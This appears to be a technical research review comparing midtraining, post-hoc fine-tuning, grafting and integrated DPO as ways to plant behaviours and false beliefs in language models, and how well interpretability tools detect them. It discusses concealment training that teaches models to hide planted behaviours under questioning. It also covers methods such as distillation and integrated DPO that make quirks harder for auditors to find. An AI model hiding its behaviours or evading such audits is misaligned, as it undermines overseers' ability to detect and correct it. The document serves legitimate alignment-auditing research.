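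Other researchers reported similar damage in June 2026, after testing a range of published model organisms. Almost all were much less decisive than the models they came from. Most did well on MMLU but followed instructions less reliably and predicted ordinary web text less accurately. The Qwen organisms trained on the *AuditBench* documents also mentioned their planted content without prompting. Of 18,584 replies, 15.2% referred to the invented AI model or its maker, and 41% of a sample of those had no connection to what the user had asked.

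These tests are independent evidence that post-hoc training weakens preferences. However, they did not compare insertion points, and some of the models learned from chats instead of documents. One developer of the *AuditBench* models considers the drop in decisiveness meaningful but the other signs of damage weak. The developers trained the Qwen versions in a chat format without reasoning, which probably explains why those models later reasoned badly.

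### How grafting works

Grafting avoids a new round of post-training for each set of documents by reusing one that someone has already done. It requires the base model and the finished assistant made from it:

1. Train the base model on the synthetic documents, using the ordinary next-token loss.
2. Subtract the original base weights from the result. The difference, Δ, is what the documents changed.
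3. Add Δ to the weights of the finished assistant.

In symbols,

θ_graft = θ_post + α · Δ

where α is the strength, normally 1. Suppose that one weight is 0.50 in the base model and 0.40 in the assistant. If training the base model on the documents moves the weight to 0.53, Δ is 0.03 and the grafted weight is 0.43.

The grafted model therefore contains the base weights plus two updates, one from the documents and one from post-training, both trained from the same base model. In real midtraining, post-training starts from a model that has already learned the documents, so its update may be different. Grafting is a good approximation only when learning the documents first has little effect on that update. It would miss cases in which the documents change what the model learns from later fine-tuning, and producing that change is often the reason for midtraining on them.

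### The same documents before and after post-training

For the direct comparison, Nutter and colleagues used about 40,000 documents that Sheshadri and colleagues had generated for *AuditBench*. The documents describe PRISM-4, an invented AI model from an invented company called Nexus Research, which cares strongly about animal welfare and withholds information from users who might harm animals. Starting from Qwen3-14B-Base, the researchers built four models:

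- The control trained on 27 million tokens of educational web text, then went through post-training on 200,000 examples of chat, science and software engineering.
- The midtrained model had the same number of tokens, half of them from the PRISM-4 documents, and the same post-training.
- The post-hoc model was the finished control, trained further on the PRISM-4 documents.
- The grafted model was the finished control plus a weight update from midtraining. To isolate the effect of the documents, the researchers subtracted the control's weights from the midtrained model's, taking both from before post-training.

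They updated all the weights instead of using LoRA, and averaged most results over two training runs. To measure the planted behaviour, they gave each model 200 requests that could elicit it, and another model scored the replies from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Control | Midtrained | Post-hoc | Grafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in PRISM-4 and Nexus Research | 53% | 94–95% | 94–95% | 94–95% |
| Belief in unrelated made-up entities | roughly 30% | 5 points above control | 61% | 50% |
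| Planted behaviour | 29 | 46 | 66 | 72 |
| Preference decisiveness | 18 | 16 | 11 | 14 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82% | 92% | 3% | 65% |
| Harmless requests refused | 5% | 7% | 47% | 32% |

The control's belief in made-up entities is a rough estimate, worked out from the share of the drift that grafting avoided.

All three insertion methods taught the model to believe in PRISM-4 equally well, so a failure to learn the invented names cannot explain the midtrained model's low drift. Its belief in unrelated inventions rose by 5 points, compared with about 30 for the post-hoc model. It also kept most of its decisiveness and rarely refused harmless requests. On these measures, it looks much more like a model that has learned a few extra facts than the post-hoc model does.

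The mathematics scores are the most striking and the hardest to interpret. The midtrained model beat the control by 10 points, though the animal-welfare documents shouldn't help with arithmetic. On GPQA-Diamond, a difficult four-choice science test, the control scored 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing, while the post-hoc model scored 35%. Some of these scores probably depend on whether a model gives its answer in the expected form. Something went badly wrong with the post-hoc model, which scored 3% in mathematics, but it may still be able to do arithmetic.

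### Other explanations for the difference

The midtrained model also expressed the planted behaviour less, scoring 46 compared with 66 for the post-hoc model. Nutter and colleagues note that stronger expression often comes with more damage. The midtrained model's advantage may be partly due to its training having a weaker effect.

The learning rate clearly matters for arithmetic. The researchers repeated the post-hoc training at lower rates and measured the behaviour and the GSM8K score.

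| Learning rate of post-hoc training | Planted behaviour | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000002 | 57 | 87% |
| 0.000005 | 54 | 60% |
| 0.000007 | 56 | 13% |
| 0.00001 (two runs) | 69 and 63 | 4% and 2% |

They conclude that lower rates protect arithmetic only by weakening the behaviour. That is true relative to the main post-hoc model, but at the lowest rate the behaviour was still stronger than in the midtrained model, and arithmetic was better than in the control. The collapse in mathematics therefore resulted from one training setting and does not support midtraining.

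The mixture of data also differed. The midtrained model trained on the planted documents mixed one to one with web text, while the post-hoc model trained on the planted documents alone. Some of the damage could therefore come from the lack of ordinary text, which Minder and colleagues blame for the traces of narrow fine-tuning. This comparison cannot separate that effect from the effect of training order.

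The models also differed in what they had trained on last. The researchers tested the post-hoc model immediately after it had trained on documents, whereas the midtrained model had since trained on 200,000 assistant examples. Later chat training can reduce drift by itself. In the four-behaviour experiment, further supervised fine-tuning on chats cut the post-hoc Qwen models' belief in made-up entities from 59% to 14%, but it also cut their belief in PRISM-4 and its maker from 95% to 41%, so it didn't reduce only the drift. The midtrained model kept its belief in PRISM-4 through post-training, which makes its result more impressive. However, those fine-tuning chats taught models to hide their behaviour under questioning, so ordinary post-training might have a different effect.

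A cleaner experiment would compare midtrained and post-hoc models that show the behaviour equally strongly. Researchers would train several of each, varying the learning rate or the number of documents while keeping the share of ordinary text the same. They could then plot belief in made-up entities against the strength of the behaviour. If a post-hoc model with a behaviour score of 46 also showed only about 5 points of drift, the strength of training would explain the original result. If it still showed 20 or 30 points, the insertion point would matter in its own right.

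Even that experiment would be weak evidence about commercial assistants unless it included more post-training. Nutter and colleagues acknowledge that 200,000 examples are a fraction of what a production model receives, and their post-training included no reinforcement learning. Longer post-training might remove the remaining drift, or it might remove the planted content too. Results could also differ for other behaviours, because the researchers chose animal welfare as the one that models trained post hoc had expressed most consistently.

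### Comparisons at similar strength

Grafted models provide some of the missing evidence. In the experiments below, the grafted and post-hoc models trained on the same data, but the grafted models learned it as base models and the post-hoc models learned it as finished assistants. The table includes only cases where the planted content ended up about equally strong in both models. Strength is the behaviour score, except in the false-facts row, where it is the rate at which the model's answers reflected the false claim.

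| Experiment | Strength, grafted / post-hoc | Belief in made-up entities, grafted / post-hoc | Decisiveness, grafted / post-hoc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, one behaviour | 40 / 38 | 13% / 55% | 35 / 29 |
| Qwen3-14B, four behaviours, after training to conceal them | 54 / 51 | 25% / 47% | 45 / 38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, the same | 62 / 64 | 42% / 62% | 60 / 48 |
| Qwen3-14B, five false facts | 82 / 84 | 9% / 21% | 60 / 33 |
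| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one behaviour | 54 / 50 | 14% / 15% | 63 / 57 |

The behaviour in the first row was excessive praise for ideas from users who say they do safety research at Anthropic. It is also one of the four behaviours in the next two rows, so the first two rows are not fully independent.

In every row, the grafted model had less drift and more decisive preferences, so the strength of the planted content cannot explain the whole difference. The false-facts experiment also gives evidence about the role of data, because half of its training examples were ordinary pretraining text or instruction-following chats. Post-hoc drift was much smaller there than in the experiments with planted documents alone. This fits Minder and colleagues' explanation, although the documents and training settings also differed. The grafted models still did better with the same mixture, so both explanations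 are probably partly right.

The size of the advantage varied a lot. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, the two methods differed by only 2 points in belief in made-up entities. This could mean larger models are less prone to drift. But the training was also less effective on this model, with belief in PRISM-4 reaching only about 75%, and each method had only one run.

Later training can also remove the advantage. The concealment training in the table used both good and bad examples of replies. With only good examples, the grafted and post-hoc Llama models showed almost equal belief in made-up entities (38% and 36%), and the post-hoc models scored higher on decisiveness (53 against 45).

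A simpler remedy also works on finished assistants. Researchers can put a special tag before each training document and exclude the tag from the loss, so that the model associates the content with the tag without learning to write the tag. For the animal-welfare behaviour in Qwen3-14B, tags cut the post-hoc model's belief in made-up entities from 67% to 32% and its behaviour score from 77 to 68. Grafting without tags did about as well, with 36% and 68, and grafting with tags did better still, with 12% and 66. For the excessive-praise behaviour, however, tags reduced the post-hoc score from 41 to 12, so they can remove most of the intended behaviour.

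### How closely grafting follows midtraining

In the four-way comparison, the grafted model matched the midtrained model on belief in PRISM-4 and came close on decisiveness. It was within a few points of the midtrained model on a combined score for science questions, instruction-following and tool use. On drift, GSM8K and refusals of harmless requests, it fell between the midtrained and post-hoc models. Its belief in made-up entities was 50%, closer to the post-hoc model's 61% than to the midtrained model's roughly 35%.

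The behaviour score was the worst match. The grafted model scored 72, above the post-hoc model's 66 and far above the midtrained model's 46. Post-training probably weakened the behaviour in the midtrained model, which had already learned it, whereas the grafted model received the document update after post-training. The blackmail rates of the 120-billion-parameter constitutional models followed the same pattern. Researchers can therefore use grafting to see which way a set of documents shifts a model's behaviour, but should not rely on it to predict how much of the effect will remain after real post-training.

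Grafting can also make a behaviour weaker than post-hoc training does. Before any concealment training, the grafted Llama models averaged 43 on the four behaviours and the post-hoc ones 75, compared with 27 for the original assistant. The gap in Qwen3-14B was much smaller, at 54 against 61. Much of the Llama gap came from a question about whether an ordinary assistant would have given substantially the same reply. Nutter and colleagues suggest that the post-hoc models may overdo the behaviour, which would make them unrealistically easy to identify. It is also possible that a grafted model whose replies resemble an ordinary assistant's has learned too little to be useful.

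Chat-format data caused a different problem. The researchers trained base models on conversations in the assistant's chat template that contained bad medical or risky financial advice, then grafted the result. Post-hoc models trained on the same conversations gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 15% and 17% of the time. The grafted models did so 0.13% and 0% of the time at normal strength.

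Multiplying the update by 3 for the medical data and 2.5 for the financial data raised the rates to 15.8% and 12.2%, and most replies were still coherent. Longer training at normal strength did not produce the effect. The likely cause is a mismatch between the base weights, on which the update was trained, and the assistant weights, to which it was added. Higher strength quickly broke the models trained on false facts, so researchers have to test several strengths for each new kind of data and check that the model still behaves normally.

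### Where the advantage ends in OLMo 3

Researchers can use the published checkpoints of OLMo 3 to test how much post-training it takes to lose any benefit of learning documents before post-training. Two post-training branches, Instruct and Think, start from the same 32-billion-parameter base model. Think is trained to reason at length before it answers.

Nutter and colleagues trained a LoRA update on the animal-welfare documents at that shared starting point, and others at the end of supervised fine-tuning, at the end of preference training and at the final checkpoint of each branch. They then added each update to every checkpoint in its branch. This also tests whether the protection comes from moving an update to a different checkpoint. If so, an update learned after supervised fine-tuning should do little harm when added to the final assistant.

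It did almost as much harm as one learned on the final assistant itself. The table shows the results at the final checkpoints.

| Branch and measure | No update | Learned before post-training | Learned at any later stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, decisiveness | 61.3 | 63.4 | 31.9–44.2 |
| Instruct, separation of real and made-up entities | 72.1 | 69.5 | 41.8–48.7 |
| Think, decisiveness | 33.2 | 35.3 | 18.0–21.6 |
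| Think, separation of real and made-up entities | 34.8 | 32.0 | 18.1–20.3 |

Only the update learned before post-training left both measures nearly intact at every checkpoint in both branches. The point after which an update causes damage therefore lies somewhere between the end of base training and the end of supervised fine-tuning, so the damage doesn't require preference training or reinforcement learning. A little exposure to instructions isn't enough to cause it either, because Ettinger and colleagues had already included some instruction data in OLMo 3's midtraining.

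However, the least harmful update also taught the model least about the planted content. On the final Instruct checkpoint, belief in PRISM-4 and its maker was 24% with no update, 48% with the early update and 93% with the update learned at that checkpoint. In the models' own written answers, the researchers found no belief with the early update and 90% with the late one. The early update may have left unrelated beliefs alone simply because it barely instilled the planted ones.

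This objection applies less to the Think branch, where the early update gave a behaviour score of 51, close to the late update's 55, and still preserved decisiveness. But belief in PRISM-4 was again lower after the early update, at 74% against 89% after the late one, and only 10% of written answers expressed it, against all of them after the late update. The scores for real entities on this branch were also unusually low before any update, which the researchers suspect is related to its chat format. The OLMo 3 results are therefore good evidence about when an update begins to damage the model's preferences, but weaker evidence that the early update stored the same beliefs more naturally.

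## Is content inserted during training a harder test for interpretability tools?

Content inserted during training is probably a harder test. Narrow fine-tuning of a finished model can make planted content unusually easy to find, and mixing the content into an existing preference-training stage usually makes it harder. As of December 2026, however, no published study appears to have run the same tools on models with content inserted during pretraining or midtraining.

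### Reading the training subject from unrelated text

The doubt about model organisms comes mainly from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. Minder and colleagues ran original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions, they computed δ̄, the average difference between the two models' middle-layer activations across these texts.

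Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, turns this average into readable text in two main ways. Patchscope inserts the average into the model's activations while the model processes a word-repeating prompt, and records which words the model predicts next. Steering adds a multiple of the average at every position while the fine-tuned model writes a reply. When the researchers steered a model trained on false baking facts and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, its reply began "Science in a Glass: Cake Baking Method".

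The researchers tested 33 model organisms, most of them trained on false facts. An agent based on GPT-5 tried to work out what each had been fine-tuned on, and another model graded its answer from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally required identifying the broad subject, and higher grades required details.

| Information available to the agent | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
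| Activation differences and 5 questions to the models | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences alone | 82% | 24% |
| 50 questions to the models, no activation differences | 39% | 1% |

The agent did about as well when the researchers compared the fine-tuned assistant with the base model, so that the difference also included the original post-training. But ordinary chat training left few or no readable traces, even though it changes a model's behaviour far more than training on false facts about cakes does. The traces therefore seem to depend more on how narrow the training data is than on how much the model learned.

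To test whether the traces were a form of overfitting, Minder and colleagues removed them by replacing the part of the fine-tuned model's activation along δ̄ with the corresponding part from the original model. This raised the loss on the fine-tuning documents in all three models tested. In two of them it also lowered the loss on ordinary web text, as one would expect if the model had learned to favour the training subject in every context. The result for the third, Gemma 3 1B, was unclear because replacing almost any part of its activations did some harm.

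Mixing web text with the planted documents greatly reduced the traces. The researchers added between 4,000 and 80,000 web texts to 40,000 planted documents. Even 4,000 web texts made a clear difference, and with 40,000 web texts the agent's average grade never rose above 2. However, the models also learned the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B.

### The same quirk trained in seven ways

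If mixing in ordinary text always worked, researchers could build realistic tests without inserting anything earlier in training. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski et al.) examines whether it does, using 61 models based on OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. Each model had one of three harmless quirks: believing eight false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in military contexts.

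Six of the seven methods were post-hoc. They trained the model on synthetic documents, demonstrations (example replies that show the quirk) or preference pairs with DPO, using either the quirk data alone or the quirk data plus an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh method, integrated DPO, put the quirk into the model's original preference training.

A stronger quirk is easier to find, so the researchers adjusted the learning rate and amount of data until the versions of each quirk appeared about equally often on relevant prompts. In the OLMo models, the rates were about 30% for the cake facts (3% in the untrained model), 12% for Italian food (3% untrained) and 75% to 80% for submarines (21% untrained). The rate for the cake facts was slightly lower after training on synthetic documents. On general prompts, the quirks appeared in at most 1% of replies from the models in the main analysis.

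### Editing the original preference data

For integrated DPO, the researchers returned to the OLMo checkpoint from before preference training and repeated that stage on an edited dataset. The original had 378,301 pairs of replies, and they changed or added less than 2.5% of the total:

- For Italian food, a language model rewrote the better reply in about 1.2% of the existing pairs, roughly 4,500, and left the worse reply alone.
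- For submarines, they added about 7,000 pairs from another dataset, with the better reply rewritten to mention submarines.
- For the cake facts, about 2.4% of the data, or 9,000 pairs, was synthetic. The two replies in each pair differed only in one fact.

The post-hoc models started from the checkpoint after preference training and trained on much less data. The submarine model that used only quirk-related preference pairs trained on 368 of them, at four times the learning rate of the integrated run. The integrated model learned the quirk from many more examples, in smaller steps and among hundreds of thousands of ordinary pairs, so a shortage of examples does not explain why it was hard to interpret.

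The DPO loss itself may also discourage readable traces. For one pair it is

L = −log σ(β · [log(p(better) / p₀(better)) − log(p(worse) / p₀(worse))])

where p₀ is the probability under the model before this stage, β is a constant and σ is the logistic function. Suppose that the model develops a general lean towards cakes, which doubles the probability of both replies. The two log ratios rise equally and cancel out, so the loss doesn't change. In next-token training on documents about cakes, the same lean would lower the loss. This applies to post-hoc DPO as well, so the comparison between post-hoc and integrated DPO is the best guide to what integration adds.

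### What the tools could read

Szablewski and colleagues mainly used activation oracles, the logit lens, the Jacobian lens, and steering with activation differences. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The logit lens converts activations from an intermediate layer into word probabilities as though they came from the last layer, and the Jacobian lens also accounts for what the later layers would do. For the main OLMo results, they applied all four tools to the difference between each model and the checkpoint before preference training.

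With activation oracles and steering, the integrated model had essentially the lowest or second-lowest score for every quirk in both model families. The table shows the logit lens results for the OLMo submarine models at the last layer, with the total probability on quirk-related words in the right-hand column. The table omits the models trained on synthetic documents, whose ordinary replies already revealed the quirk.

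| Training method | Replies that showed the quirk | Probability on related words |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 3.4% |
| Post-hoc DPO, mixed data | 77.5% | 9.5% |
| Post-hoc DPO, quirk data only | 74.9% | 20.8% |
| Post-hoc demonstrations, mixed data | 76.6% | 16.2% |
| Post-hoc demonstrations, quirk data only | 75.2% | 68.7% |

The models mentioned submarines about equally often, but their logit lens readings differed by a factor of 20. The integrated model's reading was three to six times lower than even those of the two post-hoc DPO models.

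The exception was Italian food, where the integrated model had the highest logit lens score, 2.4%. I would not read much into this, because it is a single family and the score comes from the middle layer, where the researchers report that readings for this quirk did not rise above the noise. Two layers from the end, the integrated model scored 0.3% and the mixed post-hoc DPO model scored 1.9%.

The training data and the choice of model also affected how much the tools could read. Replacing the submarine data with newly generated examples made the quirk harder to read at the same rate of expression, and changing from OLMo to Gemma sometimes reordered the methods. Three different data orders gave similar results for the cake models, so chance in training probably does not explain the large gaps. However, the tools could read little from most of the cake models with any data order.

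### Why the two studies disagree about mixing

Mixing had no consistent effect in the *Lottery* models. Across eight comparisons with activation oracles on OLMo models, adding an equal amount of unrelated data clearly lowered accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Mixing tended to reduce readability under the logit lens, as in the submarine table, but many of the other readings were too close to noise to compare.

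The studies may disagree partly because Minder and colleagues fixed the number of planted documents and let the strength of belief fall, whereas Szablewski and colleagues kept the behaviour about equally strong. For the cake facts, they did this by giving the mixed DPO model about 6,750 quirk-related pairs, compared with 2,688 for the unmixed one. Some of the benefit of mixing in the earlier study could therefore have come from weaker learning. Weaker learning cannot explain all of the benefit, because the Qwen and Gemma models in that study lost much less belief than Llama did and their traces still shrank.

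The *Lottery* cake models that trained on synthetic documents also saw fewer samples, at most 1,440 rather than 40,000 or more. Minder and colleagues found that using fewer documents also weakened the traces, so the *Lottery* models may have overfit less, leaving less overfitting for the extra chat data to remove. That chat data was also repetitive, since about 36% of its source dataset was duplicates.

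In *How to train your model organism*, Wang and colleagues advise against adding chat data by default. They trained models to show demographic biases in medical questions, and in all six comparisons, mixing in chat data made the models' written reasoning easier to distinguish from the original model's. But these models had almost no readable activation traces even without mixing, so there was little for it to remove. Researchers who train on tens of thousands of similar documents have a much better reason to add ordinary text, and they should measure whether it reduces the traces.

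### Distillation as a cheaper way to hide the traces

Integrated training requires the original data and a repeat of the whole preference stage. Szablewski and colleagues also tried distillation, which trains one model (the student) on replies written by another (the teacher). They used each quirky model as the teacher for a clean model from the other family, either OLMo or Gemma. Pairing different families prevented the transfer of hidden signals that can pass between models with the same starting weights.

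At matched rates of expression, activation oracles identified the quirk in 16.3% of tests on students of trained teachers, compared with 41.1% for the directly trained models. The type of teacher made a large difference:

- Students of teachers trained on demonstrations averaged 28.9%.
- Students of teachers trained on synthetic documents averaged 21.7%.
- Students of DPO teachers averaged 5.6%.

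Students distilled from post-hoc DPO teachers scored 6.0%, below the 10.8% average for the integrated models. An integrated run took about four hours on four H100 GPUs, while a post-hoc run took about half an hour on one A100, so distillation produces a difficult test with much less compute.

The researchers suggest that post-hoc models are easy to interpret partly because their training data has an unnatural style. In distillation, a student model is trained only on the teacher's replies, which show the quirk in the teacher's usual style. But distillation does not always make the quirk harder to detect. When the teacher was an ordinary model with the quirk described in its prompt, activation oracles did well on the students, although some of these students also showed the quirk more often on unrelated prompts.

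A distilled student is still a finished model fine-tuned on a narrow set of replies. Its quirk can be hard for interpretability tools to detect even if the model didn't acquire it naturally, so a low detection score alone is poor evidence of realism.

### The missing test on pretraining

Integrated DPO changes a stage of post-training, after the model has learned to follow instructions. It also tests only part of what early insertion would involve. The quirk data is spread through a broad dataset, but the researchers tested the models at the end of the preference stage, so no further training followed.

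Szablewski and colleagues expect that the earlier a quirk is inserted, the harder it would be to detect, because it becomes more entangled with everything else the model learns. They did not test this, but it is plausible, since later training should also weaken the mark of recent learning that Krasheninnikov and colleagues found. However, some early content will be hard to find only because the model has forgotten it.

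Other papers raise similar doubts about existing benchmarks. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether interpretability tools that help on narrowly fine-tuned models also help with behaviours that arise naturally. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) acknowledges that models built by researchers may be easier to expose than natural ones. In that study, topic-based censorship in a publicly released model produced a much weaker signal than planted backdoors did.

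Nutter and colleagues' midtrained and post-hoc animal-welfare models would suit a direct test because both learned from the same documents. Their study compared the models' beliefs, preferences and abilities, but not how easily one can identify the documents' subject from activation differences.

The nearest evidence from midtraining uses the model's output probabilities instead of its activations. Banaei and colleagues tried to identify which documents they had inserted into OLMo 2 1B's official midtraining. After one exposure, methods that used only the trained model had an AUC within 0.07 of chance (0.5). Comparing the model with its exact twin raised the AUC to 0.767, but at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of other documents, the basic comparison caught only 3.8% of the inserted ones and a refined version caught 8.8%.

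Repetition made detection much easier. For scientific papers, the comparison needed somewhere between four and eight exposures to detect most of the inserted documents. After the full official post-training recipe, 89% of the average effect on probability remained, along with 74% of the AUC's advantage over chance.

These results suggest that content from midtraining can be detectable in a finished assistant but hard to find without a good comparison model. They do not show how an activation oracle would perform. Recognising a document you already have is also a different task from discovering an unknown quirk.

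### What a low score can mean

A low score may mean that the model stores the content more naturally. An ordinary model's knowledge of how to bake a cake should have little effect on its activations when the input is about football. Most of the tests above use unrelated text, so they are well suited to detecting overfitting but may miss knowledge that becomes active only when relevant.

Sparse autoencoders gave some evidence that a quirk in the Gemma models was readable in the right context. On general prompts, only one of the 12 models that Szablewski and colleagues tested this way scored above the noise. On prompts about military subjects that did not mention submarines, all five submarine models scored above the noise, including the integrated one. This would help an auditor only if they already had a reason to look at military subjects, and it did not work nearly as well for Italian food.

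The model may also have learned the content less strongly. Matching expression rates makes this less likely, but two models can mention submarines equally often and still differ in how they respond when challenged or how they use the idea in a new task. Researchers could match the models on those behaviors too. A match at a low rate is less informative because there may be little to find. The Italian food models, for example, showed their quirk in only about 12% of replies.

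Damage to the model can also lower the score. When Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 of the *Lottery* models, the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.76. In one pair with the same rate of cake-related behaviour, the model that repeated itself in ordinary conversation was harder to read. This is only a correlation, and it was not consistent in their own medical models, where a racial bias was easier to detect in better-preserved models but a gender bias was harder to detect.

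Finally, the tool may be reading the activations badly. The logit lens assumes that an intermediate layer already represents words in the same way as the last layer. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a version of the Activation Difference Lens that replaces this assumption with an estimate of the difference's effect on the final layer:

effect on the final layer ≈ J · δ̄

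Here J is a matrix, calculated from the original model, that approximates how a small change at the chosen layer alters the final activations. If the planted subject becomes readable after this correction, the model had represented it and the simpler tool had missed it. The choice of layer can matter as much. For the submarine models, logit lens readings in the middle layer were about a tenth of those near the end.

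### Separating the explanations with a twin

A twin is a cleaner comparison model than any earlier checkpoint, including the base model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* points out that a comparison with the base model cannot distinguish a deliberately installed behaviour from any other effect of post-training. Using a twin with the same post-training removes most of these other differences.

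Szablewski and colleagues tried something close to this by comparing their models with a "sibling" that had gone through the ordinary preference stage without the quirk data, though in a different order. Activation oracles and steering often gave similar results with either comparison model, but the logit lens results changed considerably. So a ranking of training methods based on one comparison model may not hold for another.

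To test pretraining insertion, researchers could train one model with the documents in its pretraining data and another with the same documents added after post-training. They would adjust the number of documents until both finished assistants used the content equally well, then run each tool with and without a twin. The results would have different explanations:

- If a tool finds the early content with the twin but not without it, the content is present and the tool depends on a good comparison model.
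- If it fails even with the twin, researchers can try prompts about the planted subject, other layers and a probe trained to recognise the content. Success with any of these would point to a limitation of the original test.
- If all of these fail although the model still uses the content, the tools are probably inadequate. If the model no longer uses it, the content may simply have faded.

Researchers also need to check for spillover from similar documents. In the midtraining experiment by Banaei and colleagues, the log-probability of scientific papers they never inserted rose by 0.0421 nats per token because the model had trained on similar papers. Inserting a paper added only another 0.0232. A tool could therefore correctly identify the general subject of planted documents without detecting any specific fact in them.

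An exact twin also makes the task easier than a real audit, since outside auditors will almost never have one. A less exact comparison model may work nearly as well. When Banaei and colleagues used Ai2's run with the same data in a different order, they kept 92% of the twin's AUC advantage over chance. To reliably detect training on a collection, they needed 13 pairs of documents with the exact twin, 14 with the reordered run, and 87 with the published checkpoint from before midtraining.

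## What does it cost in compute and in control?

Comparing early with late insertion requires taking several models through the later training stages. For small models, a single run often takes less compute than one might expect. Most of the extra compute goes to repeating the later stages whenever the documents change.

### Counting operations

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about

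C ≈ 6 · N · D

arithmetic operations. For each token, the model needs about two operations per parameter to compute its prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and training software needs about four more to work out how to change the weights.

For 8 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, the formula gives 2.4 × 10²² operations. Wei and colleagues report 2.5 × 10²² for their largest *Hubble* models, which have 8.3 billion parameters. For 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the formula gives 6 × 10²⁰ operations. The actual figure for *Hubble* is 7.2 × 10²⁰ because its "1B" models have 1.2 billion parameters.

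Resuming a run takes less compute because researchers repeat only a short part of it. Each of the main runs by Chang and colleagues lasted 2,500 steps of about 4.2 million tokens, which comes to 4.4 × 10²⁰ operations for the 7B model. Continued pretraining can take even less. The OLMo 3 7B model with planted beliefs trained on 320 million tokens over two epochs, or about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations.

### From operations to prices

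Wei and colleagues trained their 1B and 8B models on 100 billion tokens each, using Nvidia A100s. Each 1B model took 1,130 GPU-hours, and each 8B model took 7,620, or about five days on 64 GPUs. At the same speed, training an 8B model on 500 billion tokens would take about 38,000 GPU-hours, or 25 days on the same GPUs.

Two mid-October rates in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) give a rough price for the newer H100. An index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 per GPU-hour, and the median advertised rate across 36 listings was $3.53.

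The prices in the next table are based on an H100 running at 40% of its peak speed of about 990 trillion operations per second, which gives about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per hour. The *Hubble* runs reached about 58% of peak on A100s. At that efficiency, the prices would be about 30% lower.

| Training run | Operations | H100 hours | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of OLMo 3 7B's pretraining, 5.9 trillion tokens | 2.5 × 10²³ | 174,000 | $480,000–$610,000 |
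| *Hubble* 8B, 500 billion tokens | 2.5 × 10²² | 17,500 | $48,000–$62,000 |
| *Hubble* 8B, 100 billion tokens | 5.0 × 10²¹ | 3,500 | $9,600–$12,000 |
| All of OLMo 3 7B's midtraining, 100 billion tokens | 4.2 × 10²¹ | 2,900 | $8,100–$10,000 |
| *Hubble* 1B, 100 billion tokens | 7.2 × 10²⁰ | 510 | $1,400–$1,800 |
| OLMo 7B resumed for 2,500 steps | 4.4 × 10²⁰ | 310 | $850–$1,100 |
| OLMo 3 7B, continued pretraining on 320 million tokens | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 9 | $26–$33 |

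These figures are for one successful run, and training a twin doubles them. A project also needs compute for trial runs, failed runs and evaluation. The released *Hubble* models account for roughly 126,000 A100 hours by the estimates above, but the whole project used about 200,000. A researcher who budgets only for the final runs could therefore run out of compute before the project ends.

Large models also need many GPUs at once, however short the run. Training software typically stores about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, gradients and optimizer state. For 120 billion parameters, that is 1.9 terabytes, the combined memory of 24 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. Nutter and colleagues report that constitutional midtraining of the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model used 88 Nvidia GH200 chips, though it processed only about 1 billion tokens. They could not train more models of that size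 themselves, so they had no post-hoc version to compare with it.

### The cost of repeating post-training

Researchers who change documents inserted before post-training have to repeat post-training before they can see how the finished assistant behaves. If M is the cost of training on the documents, P is the cost of post-training and r is the number of versions they try, the totals are

- r · (M + P) for insertion before post-training
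- r · M for insertion into a finished assistant.

In the midtraining experiment by Nutter and colleagues on Qwen3-14B, training on 27 million tokens takes about 1.6 H100 hours by the same estimate. If the 200,000 post-training examples averaged 1,000 tokens each, post-training would take another 11.8 hours. Testing ten versions of the documents would then take 134 hours if post-training were repeated for each one, compared with 16 hours if the documents were added after post-training.

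At this scale, the difference is only a few hundred dollars. A commercial assistant goes through far more post-training. If P were 100 times larger, ten versions would cost $32,000 to $42,000, nearly all of it for post-training. The formula also underestimates the cost of reinforcement learning, in which the model must generate its own answers before learning from them.

The delay may matter more than the price. Ten successive pretraining runs of 25 days each would take more than eight months, before any post-training. Researchers can often find a faulty set of documents in an afternoon by training a finished assistant on it. Baines and colleagues note, for example, that models can learn inserted knowledge imperfectly when the documents contain negations, a problem better discovered before a long run.

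Grafting avoids most of this compute because it reuses an existing round of post-training. In the Qwen example, researchers could graft all ten versions and then post-train only the best one, which would take about 28 hours instead of 134. Both totals exclude the control model, which also has to be post-trained once. The best version still needs full post-training because grafted models can express a behaviour much more strongly than midtrained ones.

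Testing the base model before post-training also saves compute. If the model hasn't learned the planted facts, later training is unlikely to supply them, so researchers can discard that version immediately. A model that has learned the facts may still lose them later.

Combining several experiments in one run also saves compute. Ten experiments that share a control require 11 models if run separately but only two if combined. For 1B models trained on 100 billion tokens, that lowers the price from about $15,000–$20,000 to $2,800–$3,600. But researchers have to plan all ten in advance, so combining them doesn't help when each version of the documents depends on the results of the last. It would suit a comparison of ten writing styles, for example, if the documents in each style described a different invented town.

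### What researchers can no longer adjust

Inserting content early makes it hard to control how strongly the finished model will express it. In post-hoc training, researchers can save checkpoints and stop when the effect is large enough. Nutter and colleagues used saved checkpoints for their five false facts because the fully trained post-hoc models reflected the claims in 93% of answers, too many for a fair comparison with the grafted models. They chose the earliest checkpoints that matched the grafted models instead. They could not do the same with the midtrained animal-welfare model, which showed its planted behaviour less strongly than the post-hoc one. Strengthening the behaviour would have meant changing the midtraining and repeating post-training, with no reliable way to predict the result.

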